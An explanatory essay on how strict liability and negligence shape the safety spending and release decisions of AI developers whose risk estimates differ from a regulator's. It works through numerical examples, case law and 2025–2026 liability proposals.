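# Whether liability changes what AI developers do when they and regulators disagree about risk

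## How liability is meant to work, and where beliefs come in

Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying the person who suffered it. In AI, much of the debate concerns the developer, meaning the firm that builds a system and decides how much to spend on safety and whether to release it. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, but how strong a reason depends on how likely it thinks an accident is. The regulator, meaning the legislature or agency that sets the rule on the public's behalf, may think the system is much more dangerous than the developer sincerely believes it is. Lawyers and economists disagree about how liability affects the developer's conduct in that case.

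### Torts, fault and damages

Most of the relevant law is tort law, which lets a person who has been wronged sue whoever wronged them, even if the two had no contract. The person who sues is the plaintiff, and the money a court orders the other side to pay is damages. Ordinary damages match the loss as closely as money can, while punitive damages go beyond it to punish and deter. The right to sue without a contract is important for AI because many of the people a system might hurt will never have been the developer's customers. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, points out that users who are harmed can switch to a competitor, but bystanders can't put that pressure on the developer.

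Damages compensate the victim after the harm, but they deter only if someone at the developer expected them beforehand. A firm that never imagined a particular accident may compensate the victim in full, yet the prospect of paying did not influence how it built the system. Some people think tort law is fundamentally about justice between the two parties. Ramakrishnan takes a similar view in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article, but he still gives most of his attention to preventing harm, partly because risks on the scale of a biological catastrophe plausibly outweigh whatever two litigants owe each other.

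Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it fell below the standard of care, the level of precaution a court requires. Weil uses the example of an SUV that runs over a pedestrian to show how narrow the negligence inquiry tends to be. The court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but generally not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. He expects courts to be about as narrow with AI, asking whether a company used well-established safety practices but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all.

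Strict liability does affect that decision, because the developer must pay for harm whether or not it was careful. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer that pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit may hold back systems that would leave the public better off, including defensive tools.

### The four estimates behind a decision

Nobody can send the developer its bill in advance. When it decides whether to buy a safeguard, it has to work from its own estimates:

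- the chance *p* that the system causes harm without the safeguard
- the share *r* of that chance that the safeguard would remove
- the chance *q* that a court holds the developer liable if harm occurs
- the sum *D* that it would then pay

*p* × *r* × *q* × *D* is the payment the developer expects to avoid by buying the safeguard. A developer that cares only about money will buy the safeguard if it costs less than that.

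Suppose the system has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion loss, the safeguard would halve that chance, and the developer is certain to pay the whole loss if it happens. The safeguard is then worth 0.02 × 0.5 × 1 × $1 billion, or $10 million, to the developer. With the safeguard in place, the developer still expects to pay $10 million, so it releases the system if it expects to earn more than that.

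Because the four estimates are multiplied together, modest optimism about each one greatly reduces what a developer will spend on the safeguard. A developer that puts each estimate at half the figure above will spend no more than $625,000, a sixteenth of $10 million.

The chance of liability, *q*, is often well below one, and sometimes zero. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a sales agent built on an AI model that malfunctions through its developer's negligence and defrauds a consumer. Existing negligence law gives the consumer no claim, because it imposes a duty to avoid purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Even where a claim exists, the cost of proving carelessness can shrink settlements or deter people from suing. Some victims will never know whom to sue. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes an attacker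 who uses an AI tool to find a software flaw and write the malware that exploits it. The victim may never learn that AI was involved. *D* is limited too, because a developer cannot pay more than it has, whatever the court awards.

A legislature can change *q* and *D* directly, for example by easing the plaintiff's burden of proof or allowing larger awards. It has no comparably direct way to change *p*, so a developer will still multiply whatever it must pay by its own estimate of the danger.

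### Ignoring harm and misjudging it

A developer may take too little care because it ignores harm to other people, which is an incentive problem. It may also care about those people but underestimate the danger to them, which is a belief problem. The two problems can look identical from outside, but liability affects them very differently.

Leaving the safeguard aside, the regulator still sees a 2 per cent chance of a $1 billion loss, which is an expected harm of $20 million. Without liability, a developer that accepts the 2 per cent estimate but cares only about its own profit would ignore that $20 million, because strangers would bear the loss. If it were liable for the whole loss, it would count all $20 million, as the regulator does.

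Suppose a developer weighs harm to strangers as heavily as its own losses and puts the chance of harm at 0.2 per cent. Even without liability, it counts $2 million against release. If it is liable, it expects to pay $2 million and expects the victims to recover the same amount, so it still counts $2 million. To the extent that money can make up for the harm, liability doesn't change what this developer does.

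The belief ratio, *b*, is the developer's estimate of the chance of harm divided by the regulator's. Here it is 0.1, and any value below 1 means that the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents an economic model that includes both problems. In that model, making developers pay for realised harm solves the incentive problem when their beliefs match society's, but fails when they are more optimistic.

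Actual companies presumably have both problems to some degree. Liability would move a selfish developer with a *b* of 0.1 from counting nothing to counting $2 million, which is an improvement but still only a tenth of what the regulator wants. A low *b* doesn't show that the developer is wrong, since it built the system and may know things about it that the regulator does not.

### How far apart the estimates are

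Guerreiro and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Geoffrey Hinton had resigned from Google by 2023 to speak openly about the threats that AI may pose to humanity. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, and Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta have both dismissed such concerns as overblown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, fits neither camp. In a 2025 interview he said he expected serious, or potentially serious, short-term problems in cybersecurity and biology, and thought the only appropriate way to address the risks was "to ship product and learn".

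Statements from 2026 differ almost as widely. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a July briefing from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, puts developing the most powerful models in the same class as blasting and storing explosives. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported that in early December Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman called for standards to keep people in control of the future as superintelligence approaches. Yet in October eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, chiefly alleging that it made unfounded claims that its products were safe. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the case against the company includes warnings from whistleblowers and other internal watchdogs about dangers it was failing to mitigate.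 These are allegations, but they suggest that people within a single developer also disagree about risk.

Such statements do not give a value for *b*. Someone who calls the worries overblown might put the chance of catastrophe at a tenth of Hinton's figure or at a thousandth, and the payment a developer expects to make shrinks by the same factor. "The developer's estimate" is also a simplification, because when staff and management disagree, the estimate that matters is that of whoever decides on release.

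### What developers face in December 2026

In the United States, liability comes mainly from the common law, which judges develop case by case. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Product liability, parts of which are strict, might also apply, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*). Plaintiffs are now testing these questions in suits over chatbots and many other matters. Bernard and Hendrix list thirteen complaints against OpenAI from 13 and 14 October 2026 alone. Including an earlier suit by Florida, nine state courts are due to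 consider many of the same claims in parallel.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, mainly requires large AI companies to disclose the risks of their technology and their safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff note that it limits penalties to $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Taken alone, that cap limits *D* to a thousandth of a $1 billion loss, but developers can owe more because victims can still sue for their losses under tort law.

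The European Union will soon go further. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. A plaintiff must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must presume a defect in certain cases, such as an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. The directive is still narrower than full strict liability, because a manufacturer is not liable for harm without a defect, or if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The European Commission withdrew a separate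 directive on AI liability in 2025. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) describes a European Parliament divided in October 2026 over bringing it back.

Strict liability laws written for AI catastrophes are mostly proposals. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, which the institute promoted in July 2026, is a model bill for US states. It would make developers pay for catastrophic harm regardless of fault. It defines such harm as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage within a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill covers only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and whose models could do harm on that scale.

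Members of Congress have also proposed liability rules. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a House draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) covers a Senate bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Another House draft, the SAFE AI Act, would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues call its liability provisions ambitious.

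In June 2025 Weil argued that liability works well despite disagreement about AI risk, because it requires no prior consensus and makes developers pay according to the harm that occurs. In May 2026 Guerreiro and colleagues argued that disagreement makes liability fail, because an optimistic developer expects to pay too little and will release systems that society would rather hold back.

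## Strict liability and the developer who thinks the risk is low

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the standard account of strict liability, which economists developed in the early 1970s. A person or firm that might injure others spends *x* on care. The more it spends, the lower the chance *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of care for society is the one that minimizes the total expected cost, *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. Under strict liability the injurer pays for both the care and any harm, so it minimizes the same total and chooses the same *x*. The court only has to measure the harm, not work out how much care was right.

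The analysis so far assumes that everyone agrees on *p*(*x*). Franzoni (2024) drops that assumption in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*. In his model, injurers and victims hold different estimates, both compatible with the evidence, and under strict liability the injurer decides how much care to take based on its own estimate.

A developer with belief ratio *b* therefore minimises *x* + *b* × *p*(*x*) × *D*, where *p*(*x*) is the regulator's estimate and *D* is the damages. Since *b* and *D* appear only as a product, lowering *b* has the same effect as lowering *D* by the same proportion. A developer that thinks the danger is half what the regulator thinks, and expects to pay $1 billion if things go wrong, will take the same care as one that agrees with the regulator and expects to pay $500 million. Shavell shows that damages below the harm lead to too little care,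 so a *b* below 1 must lead to too little care as well.

### The example in numbers

Suppose an AI system could do $1 billion of harm. The regulator estimates that the chance of harm is 0.10 × exp(−*x*/20) if the developer spends $*x* million on precautions. This chance is 10 per cent with no precautions and halves with every additional $13.9 million spent. The example assumes that a court will always find the developer liable, that damages equal the harm, and that the developer can pay, so any problem comes only from the developer's belief about the risk.

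At first, each $1 million of precaution removes about $5 million of expected harm. The return then shrinks, falling to $1 million when the developer has spent 20 × ln 5, or $32.2 million (ln is the natural logarithm). Further precautions would cost more than they save, so this is the right amount to spend by the regulator's estimate. The remaining chance of harm is 2 per cent, which makes the expected harm $20 million and the total cost $52.2 million.

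The developer counts only a fraction *b* of the harm that each precaution prevents, so it stops earlier, at 20 × ln(5*b*).

| *b* | Developer spends ($m) | Remaining chance of harm, regulator's estimate | Total cost, developer's estimate ($m) | Total cost, regulator's estimate ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.2 | 2.0% | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| 0.8 | 27.7 | 2.5% | 47.7 | 52.7 |
| 0.5 | 18.3 | 4.0% | 38.3 | 58.3 |
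| 0.3 | 8.1 | 6.7% | 28.1 | 74.8 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 10.0% | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10.0% | 10.0 | 100.0 |

Mild optimism does little damage here. A developer at 0.8 spends $4.5 million too little on precautions, but the ones it skips were barely worth buying, so the total cost rises by only half a million dollars. That increase grows quickly as the developer becomes more optimistic, reaching $6.1 million at 0.5 and nearly $48 million at 0.2.

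A developer whose estimate of the risk is between 0.2 and 1 times the regulator's also believes it has reduced the chance of harm to 2 per cent. At 0.5, for instance, the regulator puts the remaining chance at 4 per cent and the developer puts it at 2 per cent. If the regulator set a target of 2 per cent and accepted the developer's own risk assessment as proof, the developer could report in good faith that it had complied.

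Once *b* falls to 0.2, liability has no effect on care. The first $1 million of precaution saves $5 million by the regulator's estimate but only $1 million by the developer's, so the developer gains nothing by spending it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar effect among firms that deploy AI agents. As the price they pay for unverified failures approaches zero, their spending on checking the agents falls towards the lowest feasible level. There, the price is low because law, insurance and reputation put too little pressure on the firms. In our example liability applies in full, but the developer still takes no precautions because its estimate of the risk is a fifth of the regulator's.

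The 0.2 figure comes from the shape of the curve and is not an estimate for real companies. If a cheap safeguard prevented a thousand times its cost in harm, even a developer with a *b* of 0.01 would buy it. But whenever the best available precaution has a limited return, there is some value of *b* below which the developer buys nothing. Developers also buy many safeguards because customers dislike systems that malfunction, so "nothing" here means nothing beyond what they would buy for commercial reasons.

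A larger harm doesn't close the gap either. If the harm were $2 billion, a developer with *b* = 0.2 would spend $13.9 million instead of nothing, but the right amount would also rise by $13.9 million, to $46.1 million. As long as the developer spends something, each halving of *b* cuts its spending by another $13.9 million, however large the harm.

### Whether to release at all

The release decision corresponds to what Shavell calls an injurer's level of activity, such as how many miles a driver drives. Shavell shows that strict liability also leads injurers to choose the right level of activity if they pay for the full harm.

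Suppose the system is worth $50 million and the developer captures all of that value. The regulator would not want it released, because even with ideal care it would cost $52.2 million. A developer with a *b* of 0.5 estimates the cost at $38.3 million and releases it, expecting to gain $11.7 million. By the regulator's estimate, the release leaves the public $8.3 million worse off, partly because the developer takes less than ideal care.

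A developer only has to be slightly optimistic to get this decision wrong. Any developer with a *b* below about 0.9 will release the $50 million system, even though a developer at 0.9 would take almost the ideal level of care. This is partly because $50 million is so close to the break-even point. A system worth $500 million should be released on anybody's estimate of the risk, so the developer only has to decide how carefully to build it.

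Some systems fall in between and should be released only if the developer takes proper care. A system worth $55 million would leave the public $2.8 million better off if the developer spent $32.2 million on precautions, but $3.3 million worse off if it spent $18.3 million, as it will with a *b* of 0.5. A regulator that can't set the developer's level of care may therefore have reason to oppose a release it would otherwise welcome.

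Ramakrishnan's point that a developer receives only part of a system's benefit counteracts its optimism about risk. If the developer in the example could collect only $35 million of the $50 million, it would still expect a cost of $38.3 million and would withhold the system, as the regulator wants. But the two errors cancel only by luck, since the same developer would also withhold a system worth $90 million to the public if it could collect only $35 million of that.

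### Optimism about the danger and optimism about the safeguards

A single ratio describes optimism accurately only if the developer's risk estimate is the same fraction of the regulator's at every level of spending. Franzoni separates two beliefs that the ratio combines. An injurer may believe that harm is less likely than the victim thinks, that precautions do more to prevent harm than the victim thinks, or both.

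Suppose first that the developer's estimate of the risk is one percentage point below the regulator's, however much it spends on safety. Perhaps the regulator worries about a kind of misuse that no available safeguard would prevent, and the developer thinks such misuse is far-fetched. They still agree on how much each safeguard reduces the risk, so the developer spends the full $32.2 million, and an inspector who looked only at its safety work would find no fault. But the developer puts the remaining risk at 1 per cent and the total cost at $42.2 million, while the regulator puts them at 2 per cent and $52.2 million. The system is worth $50 million, so the developer releases it.

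Now suppose that both sides start from a risk of 10 per cent but the developer overrates its safeguards. It thinks every $6.9 million spent halves the risk, while the regulator thinks halving it takes $13.9 million. In the formula, 10 replaces 20, so the developer spends 10 × ln 10, or $23.0 million, and believes it has cut the risk to 1 per cent. The regulator puts the remaining risk at 3.2 per cent. For the first $13.9 million, the developer values each extra dollar of precautions more than the regulator does, because it thinks they work so well. After that it values them less, because it believes there is little risk left to remove, and it stops spending when the regulator would continue.

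That pattern explains why optimists can also take too much care, as the legal scholar Eric Posner pointed out in 2004. An optimist who only scales the risk down won't do this, because every precaution then looks less valuable than it is. The optimist has to think that precautions work better than they do, and the right level of spending has to be low enough that the optimist still overestimates the benefit of spending more.

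Weak safeguards can produce those conditions. Suppose the regulator thinks it takes $41.6 million to halve the risk. The right amount to spend is then $30.7 million, which leaves a 6 per cent chance of harm. A developer that thinks $20.8 million is enough to halve the risk will spend $36.1 million, about $5.5 million too much. But a developer that thinks $6.9 million is enough will spend only $23.0 million, which is too little.

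The extra care is a fairly harmless mistake, since the additional $5.5 million prevents $5.2 million of expected harm. The release decision can be a more serious one. This careful developer estimates a total cost of $66.1 million, so it would release a system worth $80 million, even though the regulator puts the cost at $90.7 million or more. A large safety budget therefore doesn't by itself show that a developer takes the danger as seriously as the regulator does, since the developer may be overestimating how much the spending reduces the risk.

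Franzoni also describes a case in which both sides believe the activity is safe beyond some threshold but disagree about where that threshold is. An AI developer might think a model is safe once it has passed a certain set of tests, while the regulator thinks it needs a much longer set. The developer will run the shorter set and stop. Larger damages would hardly change its decision, because it sees no remaining risk of having to pay them.

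### Multiplying damages by 1/*b*

If optimism has the same effect as a cut in damages, raising damages can offset it. A developer with a *b* of 0.5 would face damages of twice the harm, and one with a *b* of 0.1 would face ten times the harm. The developer then multiplies *b* × *p*(*x*) by *h*/*b*, the two *b*s cancel, and it acts as if it shared the regulator's estimate. In the running example, it would spend $32.2 million and expect a total cost of $52.2 million, so it keeps the $50 million system off the market.

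The law and economics literature has a much older multiplier of the same form. Hylton and Miceli (2004), in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?*, trace it to Jeremy Bentham, but find that the simple version doesn't apply everywhere. Shavell states that an injurer that pays in only a fraction *q* of the cases where it should ought to face damages of *h*/*q*, where *h* is the harm. If a firm that dumps toxic waste at night gets caught one time in four, it should pay four times the harm. Shavell is otherwise wary of damages above the harm, because they can lead to excessive care and discourage worthwhile activities.

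Multiplying damages by 1/*b* is much harder than multiplying them by 1/*q*. An agency can at least try to find out how often polluters escape, but the belief ratio depends on what a developer thinks. Under a 1/*b* rule, the firms that seem most confident pay the most, so every firm has a reason to claim that it fully agrees with the regulator. Franzoni uses a different argument to reach damages above the harm for optimistic injurers, but has to assume that lawmakers can find out what the parties believe.

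A legislature could instead choose one multiplier for everybody, but developers differ. The table shows what three of them would spend, in millions of dollars, when the right amount is 32.2.

| *b* | Damages equal to the harm | Damages of twice the harm | Damages of ten times the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.2 | 46.1 | 78.2 |
| 0.5 | 18.3 | 32.2 | 64.4 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 32.2 |

Double damages lead the developer in the middle row to spend the right amount and the one in the top row to spend too much. The most optimistic developer, which the regulator has most reason to worry about, still spends nothing. Tenfold damages make it spend, but the developer that agrees with the regulator would then face a total cost of $98.2 million, so it would abandon a system worth $90 million that the regulator wants released.

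Even a regulator that knew each developer's estimates exactly would have trouble, because a single damages multiplier can correct both care and release only when the developer's optimism is proportional. For the developer that overrates its safeguards, damages of 2.5 times the harm would raise spending on care to $32.2 million. But the developer would then estimate the remaining chance of harm at 0.4 per cent and its total cost at $42.2 million, so it would still release the $50 million system. A multiplier works even less well for the developer whose estimate is one percentage point too low. That developer was already taking the right care, and doubling its damages would raise its spending to about $46 million without stopping the release.

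Luppi and Parisi (2016) recommend something close to the opposite. They model optimistic injurers and optimistic victims, and conclude that the most effective correction may often be to "forgive" optimism by shielding optimists from liability. That might make sense where someone else would prevent the accident if they had to bear the loss. It seems unlikely to help with an AI developer whose victims are strangers who can do little to protect themselves from a system they have never used.

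### When the developer can't pay

These multipliers work only if the developer can pay the damages. Suppose the developer with a *b* of 0.1 has $5 billion. The multiplier would raise damages to $10 billion, but the developer can lose only the $5 billion it has. It will therefore spend 20 × ln 2.5, or $18.3 million, the same as the developer with a *b* of 0.5 spends with no multiplier. Raising the award to $20 billion or $100 billion would not change that spending.

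Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after the legal term for a defendant who can't pay what a court awards. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), an injurer with $30,000 treats an accident that would make it liable for $100,000 the same as one that would make it liable for $30,000. A power company with $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage, and spend too little on running it safely. Shavell proves that under strict liability, an injurer whose assets are below a certain level takes no care, and that above that level its care rises with its assets.

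In the running example, even a developer that fully agrees with the regulator will spend nothing on care if its assets are $200 million or less. An optimistic developer stops spending at a higher level of assets, because its spending depends on *b* times the amount it can actually lose and reaches zero when that product falls to $200 million. A developer with $400 million and a *b* of 0.5 therefore spends nothing, although neither its limited assets nor its optimism would have been enough on its own.

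Shavell noted in a later survey that money a nearly insolvent firm spends on precautions is money its victims might otherwise have collected, so precautions cost the firm slightly less than their price. In theory, this could lead the firm to take too much care. But the discount is no larger than the chance of an accident, and in the example it changes spending by less than $1 million for a developer with exactly $1 billion.

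The limit matters most for the largest harms. If the harm rises to $100 billion and the probabilities stay the same, the right amount of care becomes $124.3 million. A developer that agrees with the regulator but has only $5 billion will spend $64.4 million. With a *b* of 0.1 it will spend $18.3 million. A developer may also have fewer assets when the judgment arrives than when it decides how much to spend on care, since an accident on that scale could ruin its business first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to build artificial general intelligence, considers the extreme case of an existential catastrophe, after which no legal system would survive to collect anything beyond the collateral that the developer had posted in advance.

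One response is to make developers pay extra damages for the harms they can afford. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) study products such as self-driving cars, which cause ordinary accidents but may also carry an extreme risk too large for full liability to be practical. They find that charging more than the actual harm in ordinary cases can discourage excessive autonomy and leave society better off, even when it hurts research and development. Proposals for punitive damages after near misses have a similar aim. However, a developer that thinks ordinary accidents are unlikely will still discount the extra damages.

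Shavell considers several other remedies, most of which raise the financial stakes or the punishment without changing the developer's estimate of the risk. A legislature could require a minimum level of assets, but in the example a $1 billion minimum would exclude a start-up with $100 million, which could easily cover the $20 million of expected harm that remains after proper care. Criminal penalties can deter people who have nothing left to lose financially, but an executive who thinks the accident won't happen will discount the threat of prison just as the firm discounts damages.

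It is more promising to extend liability to a parent company or another firm with some control over the developer. This puts more assets at stake and brings in a second estimate of the risk. If that firm's estimate is closer to the regulator's, it has a reason to insist on precautions that the developer thinks pointless. If it shares the developer's optimism, the extra assets still help, but the firm gives the possible loss the same low probability as the developer does.

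Direct safety regulation avoids the problem when it comes to care, because the developer has to take the required steps whatever it believes about the risk. Shavell notes that it doesn't correct the decision whether to undertake the activity at all. A firm that only has to follow the rules doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may go ahead with an activity that isn't worth the risk.

### The pessimistic developer

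A developer may also think the risk is higher than the regulator does. If it thinks harm is twice as likely, its *b* is 2, and it spends $46.1 million on precautions. That is $13.9 million more than the regulator would want, and the extra spending prevents only $10 million of expected harm. The net loss is $3.9 million, compared with $6.1 million for a developer whose *b* is 0.5.

Pessimism causes a larger loss in the decision whether to release. This developer expects a total cost of $66.1 million, so it would hold back a system worth $60 million that the regulator would want released. Setting damages at half the harm would, in theory, correct both decisions. But any victims would recover only half their losses, and a court would have to explain to them that this was because the developer had overestimated the risk.

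If several firms could each build the $50 million system, the pessimists, those with a *b* above 0.9, would decline and the rest would go ahead. The system will be released if even one firm is optimistic enough, even when the average developer agrees exactly with the regulator.

Pessimism can even make up for a lack of money. In the running example, a developer with $500 million and a *b* of 2 will spend $32.2 million, which is the right amount, because it stands to lose half as much as it should but thinks the loss is twice as likely as the regulator does. If new evidence led it to accept the regulator's estimate, it would spend only $18.3 million.

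## Negligence, where a court's estimate replaces the developer's

Strict liability leaves the developer to decide how much care is worth taking, whereas under negligence a court decides after the accident, using its own estimate of the risk. Expecting this, an optimistic developer may pay for precautions it thinks are pointless.

### Why an honest mistake is no defence

The leading case is *Vaughan v Menlove* (England, 1837). Menlove had built a hayrick close to Vaughan's cottages. Damp hay can heat up until it ignites, and people warned Menlove for weeks that his might. He had insured his stock and said he "would chance it". He cut a chimney through the rick, but it caught fire anyway and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgment and should not suffer for lacking the highest order of intelligence. The judges rejected this because a standard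 based on each person's own judgment would vary as much as the length of people's feet. They asked instead what a man of ordinary prudence would have done.

Courts now compare a defendant's conduct with that of a "reasonable person". Under a California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. A developer's sincere belief that its system was safe is no defence if a reasonable developer would have recognised the danger.

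Judge Learned Hand gave the test a more economic form in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss. If the burden is smaller, leaving out the precaution is negligent. In the running example, applying this test to one precaution after another gives a standard of care of $32.2 million, provided the court estimates the risk as the regulator does.

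Franzoni argues that the probability in Hand's formula should come from the potential victims, because they bear the loss once the injurer has met the standard. If the victims disagree, he would use their average belief. Two states could then set different standards for the same system only because people in one think harm is more likely.

The objective standard can make people liable for harm they didn't expect, but it won't necessarily deter them. Menlove didn't expect a fire, so the prospect of liability hadn't persuaded him to take the rick down. He was still liable for the cottages, because his own belief about the risk was no defense.

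### The drop in liability at the standard

Negligence can still influence a developer that is optimistic about risk, because liability drops abruptly at the standard of care. As Shavell explains, an injurer that falls slightly short of the standard pays for the whole harm, while one that just meets it pays nothing. The last bit of care needed to meet the standard therefore removes all of the liability, even if it barely reduces the danger.

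Under strict liability, the developer with a *b* of 0.5 spends $18.3 million on precautions and expects to pay another $20 million in damages, for a total of $38.3 million. Under negligence, if the standard is $32.2 million, it can either do the same or spend $32.2 million and owe nothing. It will meet the standard, although it thinks the extra $13.9 million of precautions prevents only $10 million of harm.

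The table compares the two rules, in millions of dollars. Meeting the standard always costs $32.2 million, so the developer complies whenever the figure in the second column is higher.

| *b* | Expected cost of ignoring the standard, developer's estimate | Spending under negligence | Spending under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 |
| 0.8 | 47.7 | 32.2 | 27.7 |
| 0.5 | 38.3 | 32.2 | 18.3 |
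| 0.4 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.3 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |

Ignoring the standard costs at least 20 × ln(5*b*) + 20, and meeting it costs 20 × ln 5. These are equal when *b* is 1/*e*, or about 0.37 (*e* is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.72). Every developer whose *b* is higher complies in full. Under strict liability, the optimists among them would take too little care. A developer whose *b* is lower ignores the standard, accepts that it will be liable if something goes wrong, and spends what it would have spent under strict liability.

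The threshold of 0.37 depends on the curve in the example, but there will be one wherever the standard is expensive to meet. A court that knows it is dealing with an extreme optimist may therefore do better to set a slightly lax standard that everyone meets than a perfect one that the most optimistic developers ignore. Suppose the court asks for $28 million instead of $32.2 million. The developer with a *b* of 0.3 will now comply, which reduces the total cost, by the regulator's estimate, from $74.8 million to $52.7 million. The other developers will do a little less, but that adds only about $0.5 million to the cost of each release.

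### What a careful developer still releases

A developer that meets the standard pays for its precautions but not for the harm that remains. The $50 million system costs it $32.2 million rather than $52.2 million, so it releases the system and expects to make $17.8 million. The regulator estimates that the release leaves the public $2.2 million worse off. Even a developer that fully agrees with the regulator will do this, so optimism isn't the cause. Shavell identifies this as the general weakness of negligence: injurers take the right care each time they act, but they act too often.

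For the developer with a *b* of 0.5, negligence is still the better rule for this system. The developer would release it under either rule, but under strict liability it would take less care and leave the public $8.3 million worse off. Strict liability is the better rule for a system worth between $32.2 million and $38.3 million, which this developer would withhold under strict liability but release under negligence.

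A court could correct the release decision by treating the release itself as careless. Weil doubts that courts will do this and expects them to ask only narrow questions about care. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that some failures come from behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent, so a court could not name a precaution the developer should have taken.

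Ramakrishnan thinks Weil is wrong about the law. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He accepts that judges sometimes dismiss such claims, partly out of deference to social norms. People accept ordinary driving, but he sees no norm of accepting the release of a dangerous AI system on the grounds that nobody could have predicted its behaviour.

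Ramakrishnan seems to have the better argument about what the law allows, because the jury instruction does not distinguish between releasing a system and releasing it carelessly. Weil's claim is partly a prediction about what courts will do, and the suits so far don't test it. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by calling dangerous behaviour unpredictable or unpreventable. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

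If Ramakrishnan is right, the public can end up worse off when developers are optimistic. Suppose courts treat any release of the $50 million system as negligent. No amount of care then frees the developer from liability, so the drop at $32.2 million disappears. A developer that agrees with the regulator will hold the system back, as it should. The developer with a *b* of 0.5 expects a total cost of $38.3 million, so it releases anyway, and it cuts its precautions to $18.3 million because spending the rest would no longer free it from liability. The public is then $8.3 million worse off instead of $2.2 million.

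Ramakrishnan also sees an advantage in not making developers pay for all the remaining harm. He imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever a user uses the answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse too often. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the information was unjustified.

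The same point applies to the system worth $90 million to the public but only $35 million to its developer. A developer with a *b* of 0.5 would withhold it under strict liability, but would release it and take full care under negligence. Defenders of strict liability would rather subsidise beneficial AI, but Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy leaves the developer with the same reason to block a particular capability. Subsidising each useful capability would take more expertise than a legislature is likely to have.

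### Why Teitelbaum and Franzoni reach different answers

Economists disagree about which rule suits an optimist. Joshua Teitelbaum's *A Unilateral Accident Model under Ambiguity* (2007) describes an injurer who has an estimate of the risk but doesn't fully trust it, and so gives extra weight to the best or worst outcome. Teitelbaum finds that neither rule is efficient in general, but that negligence is more robust to ambiguity. Similarly, care in the running example stays at $32.2 million as *b* falls from 1 to 0.37.

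Franzoni favours strict liability, with damages greater than the harm, whenever the injurer thinks harm is less likely than the victims do. The difference arises largely because he treats moving the loss to the side that thinks it less likely as a benefit in itself.

Suppose *b* is 0.5 and the potential victims share the regulator's estimate. Franzoni's formula then sets damages at twice the harm. Multiplying the harm by 1/*b* gives the same result here, but may not for other curves. The developer spends $32.2 million on precautions, which leaves a 2 per cent chance of harm by the victims' estimate and 1 per cent by its own. The victims expect to suffer $20 million of harm and collect $40 million, so they expect to come out $20 million ahead. The developer expects to pay $20 million in damages on top of its precautions, or $52.2 million in all. The net cost to the two sides together is $32.2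 million.

Under negligence the developer also spends $32.2 million, and the victims expect to lose $20 million, for a total of $52.2 million. By Franzoni's accounting, strict liability therefore costs $20 million less, even though the precautions and the chance of an accident are the same under both rules. The whole difference arises because the two sides disagree about how often the developer will have to pay.

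An agreement like this resembles a bet, and Franzoni tests it with a "no betting" criterion that Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues proposed in 2014. A change passes if both sides favour it given their own beliefs, and if there is also some single belief under which both would expect to benefit. The second condition is meant to exclude cases like a lawsuit that goes to trial only because both sides are sure they will win.

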